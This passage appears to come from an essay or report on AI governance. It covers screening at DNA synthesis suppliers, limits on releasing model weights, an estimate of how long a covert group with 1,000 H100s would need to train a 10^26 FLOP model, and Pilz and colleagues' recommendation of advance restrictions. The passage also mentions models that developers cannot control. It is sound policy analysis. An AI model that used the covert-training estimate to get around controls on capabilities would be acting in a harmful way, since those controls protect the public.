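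Controls on physical supplies remain more effective in this case because they don't depend on the price of computation. A company that makes DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences whether the customer designed them on a supercomputer or a laptop. Screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, and it does nothing against hacking or manipulation, which need no special materials.

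When a capability favours attackers and needs no physical supplies, governments can only try to slow its spread. Restricting release, protecting weights and limiting access would leave training a new model as the main way to get it. On the estimates above, a covert group with 1,000 H100s could still need more than two years, including a year-long training run, to reach a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare such restrictions in advance, including possible moratoria on particular research. They also point out that a leading developer can refuse to deploy a model it cannot control, but cheaper training will eventually let someone else build one.
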